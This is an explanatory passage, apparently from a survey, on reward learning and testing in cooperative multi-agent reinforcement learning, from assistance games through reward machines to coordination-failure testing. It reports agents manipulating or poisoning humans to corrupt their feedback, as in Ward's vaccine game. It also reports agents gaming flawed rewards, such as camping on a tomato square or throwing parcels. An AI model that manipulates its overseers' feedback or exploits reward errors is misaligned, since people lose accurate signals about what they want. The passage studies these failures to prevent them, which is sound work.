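The game is a Dec-POMDP, but it is easier than most because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. The researchers prove that a single-agent problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states has the same solution, and that the robot needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. Two warehouse robots that each see a different part of the floor would have the private observations that make Dec-POMDPs so hard to solve.

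### When the robot misjudges the human

The best joint policy requires the players to agree on it before the human sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can program a person this way, so the robot has to guess how people behave.

A robot that misjudges how often the human makes mistakes can become confident in the wrong goal. Suppose θ is 0.6, but the human slips and makes two staples. A robot that assumes people never make mistakes permanently rules out every θ above 0.5. It makes 90 staples, worth 36, when 90 paperclips would have been worth 54. A robot that expects a slip in one demonstration out of ten would also choose staples at first, but it would switch to paperclips if the human then made two paperclips twice in a row. In the navigation task, results were best when the robot expected a moderate amount of error. If it expected pure randomness, it learned nothing.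 If it expected perfection, many different rewards implied the same route, so the human couldn't signal which was right.

Wrongly assuming that a human is teaching is worse than wrongly assuming that they aren't. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) compares a literal human, who just does the task well, with a pedagogic one, who chooses actions to teach. A literal robot expects the former and a pedagogic robot the latter. The paper proves that in any game with a common payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic human does better than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. In the example with θ at 0.49, the literal robot and pedagogic human earn 51. With the pedagogic robot and literal human, the human makes two staples, the robot makes 90 more, and they earn 46.92.

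Training may also fail to produce a robot that learns about the human, even when the robot has an incentive to. *ColorGrid* (2025) tests this on a grid of coloured blocks. At any moment, one of three colours gives the team a reward of 1 and the other two give −1, and the rewarding colour changes about once every 48 steps. A leader knows the rewarding colour, and a follower has to infer it from what the leader collects. In one test, the researchers used IPPO, a standard method in which each agent learns separately, to train a follower alongside a fixed leader.

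The follower collected every block when the average reward for a random block was positive, and avoided them all when it was negative. It often collected the right colour only when the average was exactly zero. Watching the leader would have earned more reward in every version, but the follower first had to discover by chance the link between the leader's behaviour and the reward, and a simpler habit was usually easier to learn. These runs used a single random seed, so the pattern may not be reliable.

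### The written reward as evidence

Designers who have already written a reward have given the robot useful evidence, even if the reward is wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, suggest reading it in light of the environment it was written for. They assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the training environment, as judged by the true reward. If r̃ is the written reward and r is a candidate for the true one, Bayes' rule gives

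P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r) × exp(β · V(r̃, r)) ÷ Z(r)

P(r) is the probability of r before the robot sees what the designers wrote. V(r̃, r) is the value, measured by r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in the training environment. β measures how reliably designers pick a good reward. Z(r) is the sum of exp(β · V(r′, r)) over every reward r′ they could have written, which makes the probabilities of those choices add up to 1.

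Suppose the training warehouse has no people in it, and the robot considers two candidate rewards that start out equally likely. Harming a person reduces the reward by 100 under one candidate and has no effect under the other. No behaviour in the training warehouse could harm anyone, so V is the same for both candidates, as is Z, and the two remain equally likely. The written reward leaves out people, but the robot can't infer from this whether they matter.

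The robot then moves to a new warehouse, where it can take a short route worth 10, on which it would hit a person, or a long route worth 8.

| Route | Value if harm costs 100 | Value if harm costs 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −90 | 10 | −40 |
| Long | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Unlike a robot that took the written reward literally, this robot chooses the long route. It would do so as long as it gave the candidate that penalizes the short route a probability above 2%.

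The conclusion reverses if the training warehouse had the same two routes and the same person standing there. Suppose the designers could have written a reward that leads to the long route or one that leads to the short route, and they wrote the second. With β at 0.1, designers who gave harm a penalty of 100 would do this about once in 18,000 times, and designers who didn't mind harm would do it 55% of the time. The robot now puts the chance that harm matters at about 1 in 10,000, so it takes the short route and hits the person. Even if the designers had only forgotten about people, the method treats their choice of reward as strong evidence that they don't care about harm.

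Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they use one simple model of designers' errors and propose studying models that allow for systematic mistakes. A lower β helps in this case. The robot would return to the long route if it estimated that even designers who cared would write the harmful reward a little over 1% of the time.

### Expected value and the worst case

The expected values favour the long route only because the candidates include a penalty for hitting a person and no reward for it. If we add a third candidate in which hitting a person earns 100, and make all three equally likely, the average effect of harm is zero. The short route is then worth 10 again, and the robot takes it. In theory, this is the right choice for a robot with those beliefs. In the assistance game too, a robot acting alone after its lessons does best to use its average estimate. But nobody would endorse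 the beliefs that lead the robot to take the short route here.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore plan for the worst case. They sample candidate rewards and choose the path whose lowest value across the sample is highest. In the warehouse, the short route's worst value is −90 and the long route's is 8, so this method chooses the long route. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several versions of this method, including taking the worst case for each state separately or for the whole path. Taking it for each state worked much better in the 2017 tests, probably because the worst cases for different kinds of terrain could then come from different sampled rewards.

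Worst-case planning needs a sensible zero point. If the designers measure every value relative to the long route, the robot leaves that route only when another is better under every candidate. Measuring relative to the short route biases the robot toward the short route instead. The best results came from setting the value of the average behaviour in the training environment to zero.

The main tests used a grid where designers had planned for dirt, grass and a target, and where lava appeared only after training. Robots that inferred the true reward mostly avoided the lava, while robots that followed the written reward often drove into it. This difference held even when the robots had no lava detector and saw only 50 raw measurements of each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when the designers first trained a program to label each square as dirt, grass or target and based the reward on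 those labels. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the robots that followed the written reward. The robots that inferred the true reward had a harder inference to make, because they had to find a reward on the raw measurements that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

A cautious robot also avoids good things that it hasn't seen before. If an unfamiliar doorway is equally likely to be worth 40 or −10, going through is worth 15 on average, but a robot that plans for the worst case stays away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designers follow-up questions will be important here.

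Questions help only if the true reward is among the candidates, because no evidence can raise a reward's probability from zero. The researchers used rewards that are weighted sums of features, and they note that if a robot described terrain only by its mix of red, green and blue, probably no such sum would come close to the true reward. In the warehouse, a sum of deliveries and distance travelled can't represent concern for people, so more data would only make the robot more confident in the best wrong candidate. Designers can add more features and candidates, but only ones they have thought of, and each addition increases the computation needed for inference.

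### Repairing a reward with comparisons

Inverse reward design also assumes that the written reward worked reasonably well in training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this is false for the traffic, insulin, pandemic and tomato tasks, where the proxy led to bad behaviour in the very environment it was written for. They keep the proxy but add a correction g, which a neural network learns from human comparisons:

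repaired reward = proxy reward + g

Each round has four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward. In the first round, g is zero.
2. Record runs of this policy and of a reference policy, such as an older system or one that imitates people.
3. Ask a person which run is better in each pair, with one run from each policy.
4. Fit g again to all the comparisons so far.

The fitting step uses a standard model of how people compare. If R(τ) is the total reward of run τ, then

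P(person prefers τ₁ to τ₂) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(R(τ₂) − R(τ₁)))

A run that is better by 2.2 is preferred 90% of the time. Many corrections g could fit the same comparisons, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two penalties. The first pushes g towards zero on both runs when the original proxy ranked them as the person did. The second applies when the proxy ranked them wrongly, and pushes g towards zero on only the better run, so the method tends to fix the ranking by lowering the reward of the worse one. This suits proxies that give too much credit for bad behaviour.

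The following made-up example shows when this works. A robot chooses one of four routes, and the reference policy always takes B.

| Route | Proxy reward | True reward, first warehouse | True reward, second warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 8 | 9 | 9 |

The robot first takes route A, and the person prefers route B. The correction lowers A's reward below B's and leaves the other rewards unchanged, so the robot switches to D. In the first warehouse, D is the best route, and one comparison was enough to find it. In the second warehouse, C is better than D. But the person prefers D to B, and the proxy also ranks D above B, so the method makes no further correction and the robot never tries C.

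### What the repair guarantees

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove two kinds of guarantee. The first covers a version that also tries other pairs of policies when it is too uncertain about the reward. If the true return is a weighted sum of known features and people's comparisons of runs follow the formula, the total shortfall from the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so four times as many rounds cuts the average shortfall per round by about half. An earlier method that learns from comparisons has the same guarantee, up to a constant factor. The experiments on the four tasks left out the extra exploration, so this guarantee doesn't apply to them.

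The second guarantee is that once the trained policy stops changing from one round to the next, it does at least as well as the reference policy. By then the person has compared the two, and the repaired reward is consistent with all those comparisons. The trained policy is the best one under the repaired reward, so it scores at least as high as the reference, which means the person also judged it at least as good. The proof assumes that training finds the best policy and that the person compares every possible pair of runs without making a mistake. It also assumes that people judge a run by how far its decisions fell short of the best ones. In the experiments, the simulated people made random mistakes and judged runs by total reward.

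In the second warehouse, the robot that settles on D satisfies this guarantee because D is better than B, even though the robot misses C. If the reference policy is poor, the guarantee is very weak.

The repaired rewards did much better than this minimum in the experiments. After two rounds, the method was well ahead of every alternative on three of the four tasks, and level with learning a reward from scratch on the fourth, traffic. In a check with nine random seeds, it significantly beat every alternative in at least one round on each of those three tasks, and no alternative significantly beat it on any task once the comparisons had begun. It also beat the approach Laidlaw and colleagues favour, which is to train on the proxy while staying near the reference policy, because these reference policies weren't good enough to stay near.

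Although the method reduces the number of comparisons needed, it still requires many. Each round took 361 for the tomato and traffic tasks, 1,521 for insulin and 6,241 for the pandemic, so two pandemic rounds needed over 12,000. A program made all of these comparisons using the true reward. The results got worse when the researchers made the program's answers noisier on the tomato task, so that a judgement that had been right 90% of the time was right only 75% of the time.

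The method needs an informative proxy reward. When the researchers started from a random reward on the tomato task, the repair failed to produce a nearly optimal policy. The reference policy doesn't have to be good, since an untrained one worked about as well.

### Accurate rewards and bad policies

A learned reward can fit almost all the evidence and still be dangerous to maximise. On the tomato task, the true reward counts each tomato only the first time the robot waters it. The alternatives that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested included a method that learned a reward from scratch. In many of its 1,800 comparisons, the person preferred the run that visited more tomato squares, so the method learned to reward every visit. The robot then stayed on one tomato square for the rest of the run.

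A learned reward can have a low average error and still be far too high for a rare action. Suppose a learned warehouse reward is off by 0.01 per step on average over the data. If throwing a parcel makes up one step in 10,000, its reward could be too high by as much as 100 without raising that average. A policy trained on this reward may throw every parcel, so an error too rare to notice in the data would affect every delivery. More generally, if the average error is ε and an action makes up a share δ of the data, its reward can be off by up to ε/δ. A low average error therefore protects the designers only if the data include enough of every action that the trained policy might take. The bound for correlated proxies fails for the same reason when a policy does things that the base policy never does.

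One remedy is to gather new comparisons from the latest policy, as the repair method does each round. If the robots start throwing parcels, the next comparisons will show it. But a reward corrected on the behavior one policy tries during training may still be wrong about other behavior. McKinney, Duan and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that learned rewards can fail when reused to train new policies from scratch. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with three of their repaired rewards, and the new policies were nearly optimal. But when they trained for much longer on the insulin task, performance eventually fell. They suggest training a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair.

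### Judging a team

With two robots, the person compares recordings of the whole floor. Suppose they prefer any day when both robots keep left, or both keep right, to any day when the robots choose different sides. A reward that scores each robot separately and adds the scores can't express this preference. Under such a reward, the two matching days have the same combined total as the two mixed days, because each pair of days includes each robot's score for left once and for right once. But if each matching day scored higher than each mixed day, the matching days would have a larger combined total. The learned reward must therefore depend on the joint action.

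Even when separate scores can express the preference, comparisons of whole days don't show which robot earned the approval. Adding 5 to robot 1's score for every day and subtracting 5 from robot 2's changes neither the totals nor the predicted preferences. It can also be unclear which actions the person values. If they prefer a day when robot 1 delivers ten parcels and robot 2 stays parked to a day when each delivers four, they may care only about the total number of parcels, or they may like having robot 2 out of the way. A comparison where only robot 2's work changes would help distinguish these explanations, much as a difference reward isolates one agent's contribution.

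Designers can avoid the question by giving both robots the full learned reward. The robots then face the usual difficulty of learning from a team reward, as well as errors in the learned reward.

If the person also works on the floor, the robots shouldn't simply copy them. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (2021) studies a learner and a human who act at the same time, but only the human knows the reward. Good cooperation may require the two to do completely different jobs. If the person takes parcels off the shelves, the most helpful robot may be one that carries the parcels to the door.

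### Several people and their feedback

The human in an assistance game teaches honestly because the human and the robot want the same thing. Several people may want different things, and then one of them can gain by answering dishonestly. Suppose two managers each say what share of the day a robot should spend in aisle 1, and the robot follows the average. One wants 60% and the other 20%, so honest answers give 40%. If the first manager says 100% instead, the average rises to the 60% that manager wants. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves such groups to later work and compares the problem to mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with designing rules under which self-interested people produce a good overall result.

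Robots may also have a reason to interfere with the feedback that other robots learn from. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2022) describes a game with two pairs, each a human and an AI agent. Each human wants a different mix of two vaccines and can tell their agent which they prefer. One agent can poison the human in the other pair, who then gives no feedback. The second agent never learns what its human wants and makes a different mix, which may suit the first pair better. Robots that truly share one reward have no such motive, since misleading a teammate would lower their own reward too. But two companies sharing a warehouse floor could create this motive if each robot learned from its own company's manager.

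Ward proposes that every agent assume all humans want similar things. The first agent can then learn about its own human's wishes from the other human's choices, and it loses that information if it silences the other human. If changing the other agent's behaviour is worth 3 and the information is worth 5, the first agent does better to leave the other human alone.

Rohin Shah objected in a comment that this is temporary at best. Once the first agent has learned all it can about its own reward, the information is worth nothing and manipulation is worth 3 again. He was also wary of building in an assumption that may be false. Ward had raised both problems in the essay, and replied that agents might stay uncertain longer if the humans were unsure of their own wishes or changed their minds. Ward was not certain that he endorsed the assumption, but had found it hard to think of a more robust solution.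 The essay is an informal summary with no experiments, so it shows that the incentive can exist but not how often trained agents would act on it.

Manipulating a person also makes their behaviour less informative to everyone else. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way, and its choice doesn't depend on what that person wants, then the person's behaviour reveals nothing about their wishes. An observer who only suspects manipulation also learns less. If a manager asks for aisle 1 and the robot assigns an even chance to a rival's robot having arranged the request, the robot has to treat it as much weaker evidence of what the manager wants, even if nobody interfered.

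## Specifying and testing a team's task

Inferring a goal takes a lot of evidence, some of which may be misleading. Designers who already know the steps of a job can write them down instead. Suppose robot 1 now works among the shelves and robot 2 near the door. Robot 1 must fetch a parcel and bring it to a table, and robot 2 must then carry it to the door. A plain bonus for each step would bring back the problem of repeated lifting, so the designers need a reward that depends on the order of the steps.

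### A reward machine for the warehouse

Neary, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe such tasks with a reward machine, a diagram of the stages a task goes through. It has five parts:

- U, the set of stages.
- u₀, the starting stage.
- Σ, the set of events that can move the task forward.
- δ(u, e), the stage that follows stage u when event e occurs.
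- σ(u, u′), the reward for moving from stage u to stage u′.

The warehouse task needs three events. F occurs when robot 1 lifts the requested parcel, H when robot 2 takes it at the table, and D when robot 2 reaches the door. The machine is then

u₀ –F→ u₁ –H→ u₂ –D→ u₃

The move to u₃ earns 1 and the other moves earn 0. Fetching the parcel again in stage u₁ doesn't change the stage, so it earns nothing.

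A separate piece of code, the labelling function, uses the simulator's state and the current stage to work out which events have occurred. The stage also supplies the memory that a Markov reward lacks. The learning algorithm keeps separate action values for each stage, so robot 2 can learn to go to the table before the handover and to the door after it.

### Splitting the machine between the robots

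To give each robot its own machine, the designers first list the events that the robot needs to know about. They then remove every arrow whose event isn't on the list and merge the two stages it joined. If two arrows for the same event lead from a merged stage to different stages, the designers merge those stages too.

| Robot | Events on its list | Stages merged | Its own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
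| 1 | F, H | u₂ and u₃ | start –F→ carrying –H→ finished |
| 2 | H, D | u₀ and u₁ | start –H→ carrying –D→ finished |

To check the split, the designers recombine the two machines. An event on only one robot's list moves only that robot's machine, while a shared event such as H must move both at once. The recombined machine must be bisimilar to the original, meaning each can match every move and reward of the other. Neary and colleagues prove that if it is, a sequence of events completes the team's task if and only if each robot's part of the sequence completes that robot's machine.

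The warehouse split passes because the recombined machine allows only the order F, H, D. It would fail if the designers left H off robot 2's list. Robot 2's machine would then have a single arrow, D, and the robot could finish its part by driving to the door without a parcel. If robot 1 then fetched a parcel and robot 2 came back to take it, both robots would have finished their parts while robot 2 was still carrying the parcel. A program can run this check, and if a split fails, the designers can add events to the lists and try again.

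The theorem also limits how far the team's success can fall below that of its members. If pᵢ is the probability that robot i completes its own machine when all N robots work together, then

p₁ + … + p_N − (N − 1) ≤ team's probability of success ≤ smallest pᵢ

If a team succeeds only when every robot does, two robots that each succeed 95% of the time will succeed as a team between 90% and 95% of the time. For ten such robots, the lower limit is 50%.

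Neary and colleagues train each agent alone. In the warehouse, robot 1 would carry a parcel to an empty table. At each step it spent there, the simulator would report with a fixed probability that robot 2 had taken the parcel. The researchers set this probability to 0.3. Each agent therefore practises with a partner that always turns up eventually. The researchers also assume that an agent's movements depend only on its own position and actions, so their theory does not cover two robots that block each other in an aisle.

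The method worked well on small grids. In one task, ten agents had to meet at one place before going to separate goals, and only agents with reward machines learned to do this in the time allowed. In another, three agents had to press buttons in a certain order to open each other's paths, and one button needed two agents at once. Agents with reward machines finished about 20 steps sooner than agents trained with a hierarchical method, which chooses among subtasks such as going to a button. With two agents, the hierarchical method did slightly better.

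A reward machine specifies a task exactly, but only in terms of the events it includes. If robot 2 crushes the parcel on the way, or drops it and drives on, the robot still reaches the door and the team still earns a reward of 1. The designers would have to add an event for damage and make sure the labelling function detects it.

### Tasks assigned after training

A team trained on one reward machine must be retrained for each new task. In *Automata-Conditioned Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2026) instead train a team on many random tasks and assign it new ones when it starts work. They write each agent's task as a deterministic finite automaton, a diagram similar to a reward machine except that it marks which stages count as finished and contains no rewards.

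In their grid worlds, agents must reach numbered tokens, some of them behind doors that stay open only while an agent stands on a button. One agent's task might be "reach token 6, then token 8". When it reaches token 6, the program shortens the task to "reach token 8". Every agent sees what remains of each agent's task, so it doesn't have to remember what has happened and can tell when a teammate needs help. The researchers prove that with a discount factor close to 1, the best policy that uses the remaining tasks instead of memory succeeds about as often as the best policy that remembers the whole episode.

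The team earns a reward of 1 only when all its tasks are complete. With this reward alone, none of the teams learned more than poor solutions, so the researchers added potential-based shaping that rewards each agent for finishing its own task.

On one layout with buttons, teams of two completed all their tasks in 82% of episodes and teams of four in 74%, using a network trained beforehand to turn automata into numbers. When the agents had to learn this translation during their own training, teams of two did slightly better, at 86%, but teams of four fell to 57%. Performance also dropped on longer tasks. The agents had trained on automata with at most five stages, and when the limit rose to ten, teams of two succeeded 52% of the time.

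Deciding who gets which task can also help. The researchers used the agents' own predictions of success to choose the assignment, which raised the success rate from 76% to 83% on a layout where four agents started in different rooms and had to avoid certain tokens. In some episodes, agents held doors open for each other, and an agent with no task of its own opened a door so that its teammate could take a shorter route.

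Yalcinkaya and colleagues assume that every agent sees the whole state and that the labelling function is known and never changes. The first assumption does not hold in RWARE, where the simulated robots see only part of the state.

### A goal given as one observation

Designers may find it easier to show the outcome they want than to list the steps. In *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025) give the team a single goal g and a function m that extracts the relevant part of what the agents observe. The team reaches the goal when m(observations) = g. For StarCraft battles, m adds up the enemies' health and g is 0.

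Their method trains two neural networks. One turns an observation o and an action a into a point φ(o, a), and the other turns a possible outcome into a point ψ(g). If an outcome later followed an agent's action, training moves the two points together. It moves the points of unrelated actions and outcomes apart. The agents then learn to choose actions that make this score as high as possible:

score = −(distance between φ(o, a) and ψ(g))

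The team can learn from battles it loses, because those battles also show which actions tend to be followed by lower enemy health. In one run, the agents first tried several ways of fleeing, then stood still and shot, and later learned to concentrate their fire on one enemy.

The researchers compared this method with MAPPO and IPPO on five maps in a fast version of the StarCraft benchmark. MAPPO and IPPO received a reward of 1 for a win and nothing else. On four maps, only the new method won any battles. On the fifth, with three Marines on each side, it won about three times as often as MAPPO, and IPPO never won. On SMACv2, where units and positions vary, MAPPO ended with a higher win rate in teams of five, but the new method did better in teams of ten.

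The comparison wasn't entirely even. The function m gave the new method a running total of enemy health, which shows progress towards a win, but the other methods' rewards didn't include this information. The experiments also don't show whether the new method beats MAPPO trained on the benchmark's usual rewards for damage and kills.

A single goal observation can leave out as much as a badly written reward. If the goal is to bring the enemy's health to zero, a team can meet it even after losing all but one of its Marines. If the warehouse designers chose "no requested parcels left on the shelves" as their goal, the robots could meet it by tipping every parcel onto the floor. Nimonkar and colleagues acknowledge that some tasks are hard to state as goals, and that the choice of g and m for a given task can affect learning.

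### Requirements added as penalties

Industrial tasks usually come with rules about how the work should be done. An early attempt to teach such rules to a team, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used a simulated factory with a 5 × 5 grid of machines. Each agent carried an item to machines that could perform its four processing tasks and then took it to the exit. The researchers turned every requirement into a number:

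| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Finishing a processing task | +1.0 |
| Each time step | −0.1 |
| Using a machine | −0.2 |
| Trying to leave the marked paths | −0.1 |
| Colliding with another agent | −0.4 |
| Failing to freeze during an emergency signal | −1.0 |

Most of these rules didn't conflict with finishing quickly, since the simulator blocked an agent that tried to leave a path or enter a full square. Even so, agents rewarded only for speed and for finishing tasks kept breaking the rules. With eight agents, adding the penalties reduced violations under all three learning algorithms tested, but the agents took longer to finish.

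An agent could finish sooner by ignoring the emergency signal. Six agents trained with all the penalties from the start learned to obey the signal but failed to finish their work within the 50 steps allowed. Ritz and colleagues then trained another team on the basic task and added the remaining penalties about halfway through training. This team kept violations low and finished on time.

Both teams ended up with the same penalties, so the difference came from the order in which they learned. A likely explanation is that early penalties discouraged the agents from exploring. However, the experiment can't show that these weights are well balanced. As described, all reward in this test came from changes in a potential that returned to zero at the end of the episode, without discounting. The rewards would then cancel, giving every policy the same return. If so, the good behaviour came from how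 the algorithm learned, not from a higher total reward for behaving well.

Gradual penalties helped less consistently in the other tests. With eight agents, independent learners under gradual penalties finished as fast as agents without the extra penalties and committed nearly as few violations as under the full set. Gradual penalties disrupted learning with VDN.

### Rules in order of priority

Weighted penalties reduce a team's reward when it breaks a rule, but enough task reward can offset them. Under a priority order, also called a lexicographic order, designers compare two joint policies by the most important rule first and consider the next objective only if the policies tie. Task reward comes last, so no number of deliveries can make up for breaking a rule.

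Suppose the warehouse designers can choose between three joint policies:

| Joint policy | Expected injuries per day | Deliveries per day | Total with a penalty of 1,000 per injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.002 | 110 | 108 |
| Careful | 0.001 | 104 | 103 |
| Parked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a penalty of 1,000, the fast policy scores higher than the careful one. The careful policy scores higher once the penalty exceeds 6,000, but this threshold depends on how many parcels each policy delivers. If someone finds a faster route that brings the fast policy's deliveries to 120, the penalty must exceed 16,000. A priority order doesn't need this adjustment, because it ranks the careful policy above the fast one however many parcels the fast one delivers.

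But a strict order ranks the parked robots first, since any risk of injury is worse than none. If every useful policy carries some risk, the team will do nothing. The designers could treat the rule as met at or below 0.001 expected injuries a day, which would rank the careful policy first. They would still have to decide how much risk to accept, but more deliveries could no longer justify exceeding that limit.

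*Cooperative Multi-Agent Alignment via Boolean Task Algebras and Team Morality Chains* (Rosen, 2026) sets out a doctoral research programme based on lists of rules ranked by priority, which Rosen calls morality chains. In his example, robots put out fires and evacuate casualties, but the rule "never harm a human" takes precedence over both jobs. He criticises common methods for safe reinforcement learning because they rely on penalties or thresholds, which don't directly express an order between rules.

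Rosen aims to find weights large enough to reproduce a priority order, so that ordinary learning algorithms can use it. Such weights exist when there are finitely many deterministic policies. The weight on a rule must exceed the largest possible gain in task reward divided by the smallest difference in violations between two policies. In the table, any penalty above 104,000 per injury ranks the policies as the strict order does. If policies can randomise, two of them can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount, and no finite weight ranks every pair correctly. Such large weights may also make learning harder, since the penalty for a single injury would outweigh the reward from thousands of deliveries.

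Rosen plans to let designers specify the task itself by combining simple goals with AND, OR and NOT, such as "at door A or door B, and not in the cold store". He and his colleagues have published MoralityGym, a benchmark for single agents, on which standard methods struggled to respect the order of the rules even when the task was simple. The extension to teams is still planned or in progress and has no results yet.

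### Reward programs written by a language model

Instead of writing the intermediate rewards themselves, designers can have a language model write them. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that repeats these steps:

1. The language model receives a description of the task, a list of quantities that the simulator can report, and summaries of earlier attempts.
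2. It writes four reward programs. Automatic checks reject programs that don't run properly or whose output could grow without limit, and the model gets a few chances to repair its errors.
3. For each valid program, a new team trains with MAPPO on the original task reward plus a fixed multiple of the program's output.
4. The system scores each team by the original task reward alone. It also measures how evenly the program rewarded the agents and how closely their actions depended on each other, and passes this information to the next round.

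The researchers ran two rounds in four kitchens from Overcooked, a game in which two cooks earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. The baseline team trained only on these points. The table shows the average number of soups per episode.

| Kitchen | Baseline | Best after round 1 | Best after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small shared room | 7.40 | 9.00 | 9.40 |
| Cooks separated by a counter | 1.60 | 2.75 | 5.15 |
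| Ring-shaped corridor | 0.15 | 5.10 | 7.65 |
| Unequal access to ingredients | 11.55 | 16.10 | 19.05 |

The biggest improvements came in the two kitchens where the baseline cooks rarely delivered anything. The baseline figure for the ring is probably a misprint. The paper gives that team an average of 13 points, or 0.65 soups, which would also fit its claim of a nearly twelvefold improvement.

The generated rewards did much better than no intermediate rewards, but the researchers didn't compare them with rewards written by hand, so these results don't show whether the language model did better than a person. The search also chose from up to eight trained teams in each kitchen, so some of the gain may come from picking the luckiest run. The reported spread measures variation between episodes played by the same team, not between training runs.

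Urgun and Gungor claim only that their system reduces the manual work in reward engineering, which involves writing and adjusting rewards by hand. The language model wrote working reward code without demonstrations or human comparisons. People still had to supply the simulator, the quantities it reports, and the task reward, which expresses what the designers want.

Selection by task reward protects against programs that teach agents to earn proxy rewards without earning task reward. If a program rewards cooks for picking up onions and they learn to keep picking up onions instead of delivering soup, the system discards the program. But selection also carries over any error in the task reward. If the warehouse designers count crushed parcels as deliveries, the search will favour whichever program best teaches the robots to throw parcels at the door, and a better search would find such a program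 sooner.

### Testing the trained team

To catch errors in the task reward, designers need a measure of success that they haven't used in training. In the warehouse, they could have someone open a sample of the delivered parcels each day and count the intact ones. If deliveries rise but fewer of the sampled parcels are intact, the task reward is flawed.

A measure loses some of this value once designers use it to choose between teams. In the Overcooked experiments, only the baseline team trained on its task score alone, but the score determined which programs were kept. If the warehouse designers train fifty teams and keep the one with the best inspection results, they may pick a team that damages parcels in ways the inspectors don't notice. They should then judge the chosen team with a new measure or a closer inspection. One measure may not be enough anyway, since a team can win every game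 while farming shields.

The tests should also include situations that the team hasn't practised. Designers can vary the parcels and shelves, as SMACv2 varies its units, and pair robots from separate training runs to see whether their conventions clash.

Random tests are a slow way to find rare failures. If a team fails from 1 in 1,000 starting positions, designers need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. To find failures faster, they need a way to guess which starting positions are likely to lead to them.

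### Searching for coordination failures

*Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) compares the returns that the agents predict. In Q-learning, each agent i has a function Qᵢ that estimates the return it can expect after each action. Agents trained on the same reward should expect roughly the same return from the same situation. If robot 1 expects 10 parcels and robot 2 expects 2, at least one estimate is wrong, and the robots may be about to get in each other's way.

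For a starting state s, let Mᵢ(s) be agent i's estimate for its best action. The Q-value gap adds up the differences over all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Mᵢ(s) − Mⱼ(s)|

Three agents that expect 100, 90 and 20 have a gap of 10 + 80 + 70 = 160. The method, DisQ, first runs 25 ordinary episodes and sets a threshold higher than about 90% of their starting gaps. It then computes the gap for each new start and runs the test only if the gap exceeds the threshold. Computing a gap takes almost no time because the agents don't have to act.

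The researchers combined DisQ with two ways of generating starts. One picks them at random. The other is a genetic algorithm that mixes the two starts with the worst results and makes small random changes. They counted an episode as a failure if its total reward was among about the lowest 5% in random testing. For some of the teams, the table shows the share of executed tests that failed. The agents in a team either shared one network or each had their own.

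| Task | Networks | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A speaker guides a listener to a landmark | Separate | 5.0% | 11.4% | 10.8% | 22.7% |
| Two agents cover two landmarks | Separate | 5.0% | 8.5% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Six agents cover six landmarks | Separate | 5.0% | 6.9% | 5.0% | 6.7% |
| Three agents cover three landmarks | Shared | 5.0% | 3.4% | 20.7% | 5.9% |
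| Two agents collect coins | Shared | 8.6% | 13.2% | 15.3% | 25.0% |
| A knight and a wizard fight zombies | Separate | 5.9% | 5.9% | 6.4% | 5.5% |

In the speaker task, the genetic algorithm with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 tests, while random testing found 1,250 in 25,000. When two agents covered two landmarks, larger gaps also went with lower rewards, so designers could use the size of the gap to decide which starting states to test first.

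DisQ made the search worse for the three agents with a shared network, where the plain genetic algorithm found far more failures. It made no difference in the zombie game, where starting positions explain only 0.4% of the variation in reward. DisQ uses only the start of an episode, so it misses disagreements that arise later. It also depends on well-trained estimates. When teams with a shared network had trained for only part of the full time, starts with large gaps often led to fewer failures than random ones.

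A low reward doesn't prove that the agents failed to coordinate. When the landmarks start far from every agent, the reward will be low even if the team does everything right. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate poor coordination from an agent's individual mistakes. The measure also relies on the reward, so a StarCraft team that farmed shields would score well on it. Designers can replace the measure with a direct check for collisions or damaged parcels without changing how DisQ selects the tests.

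Agents can also fail when their expectations agree. Suppose both sides of the warehouse aisle are equally wide, and the designers pair a robot that has learned to keep left with one that has learned to keep right. Each expects to deliver 10 parcels with its partner, so the gap is zero and DisQ skips the test, but the robots jam and deliver none. One trial run with both robots would reveal the problem.
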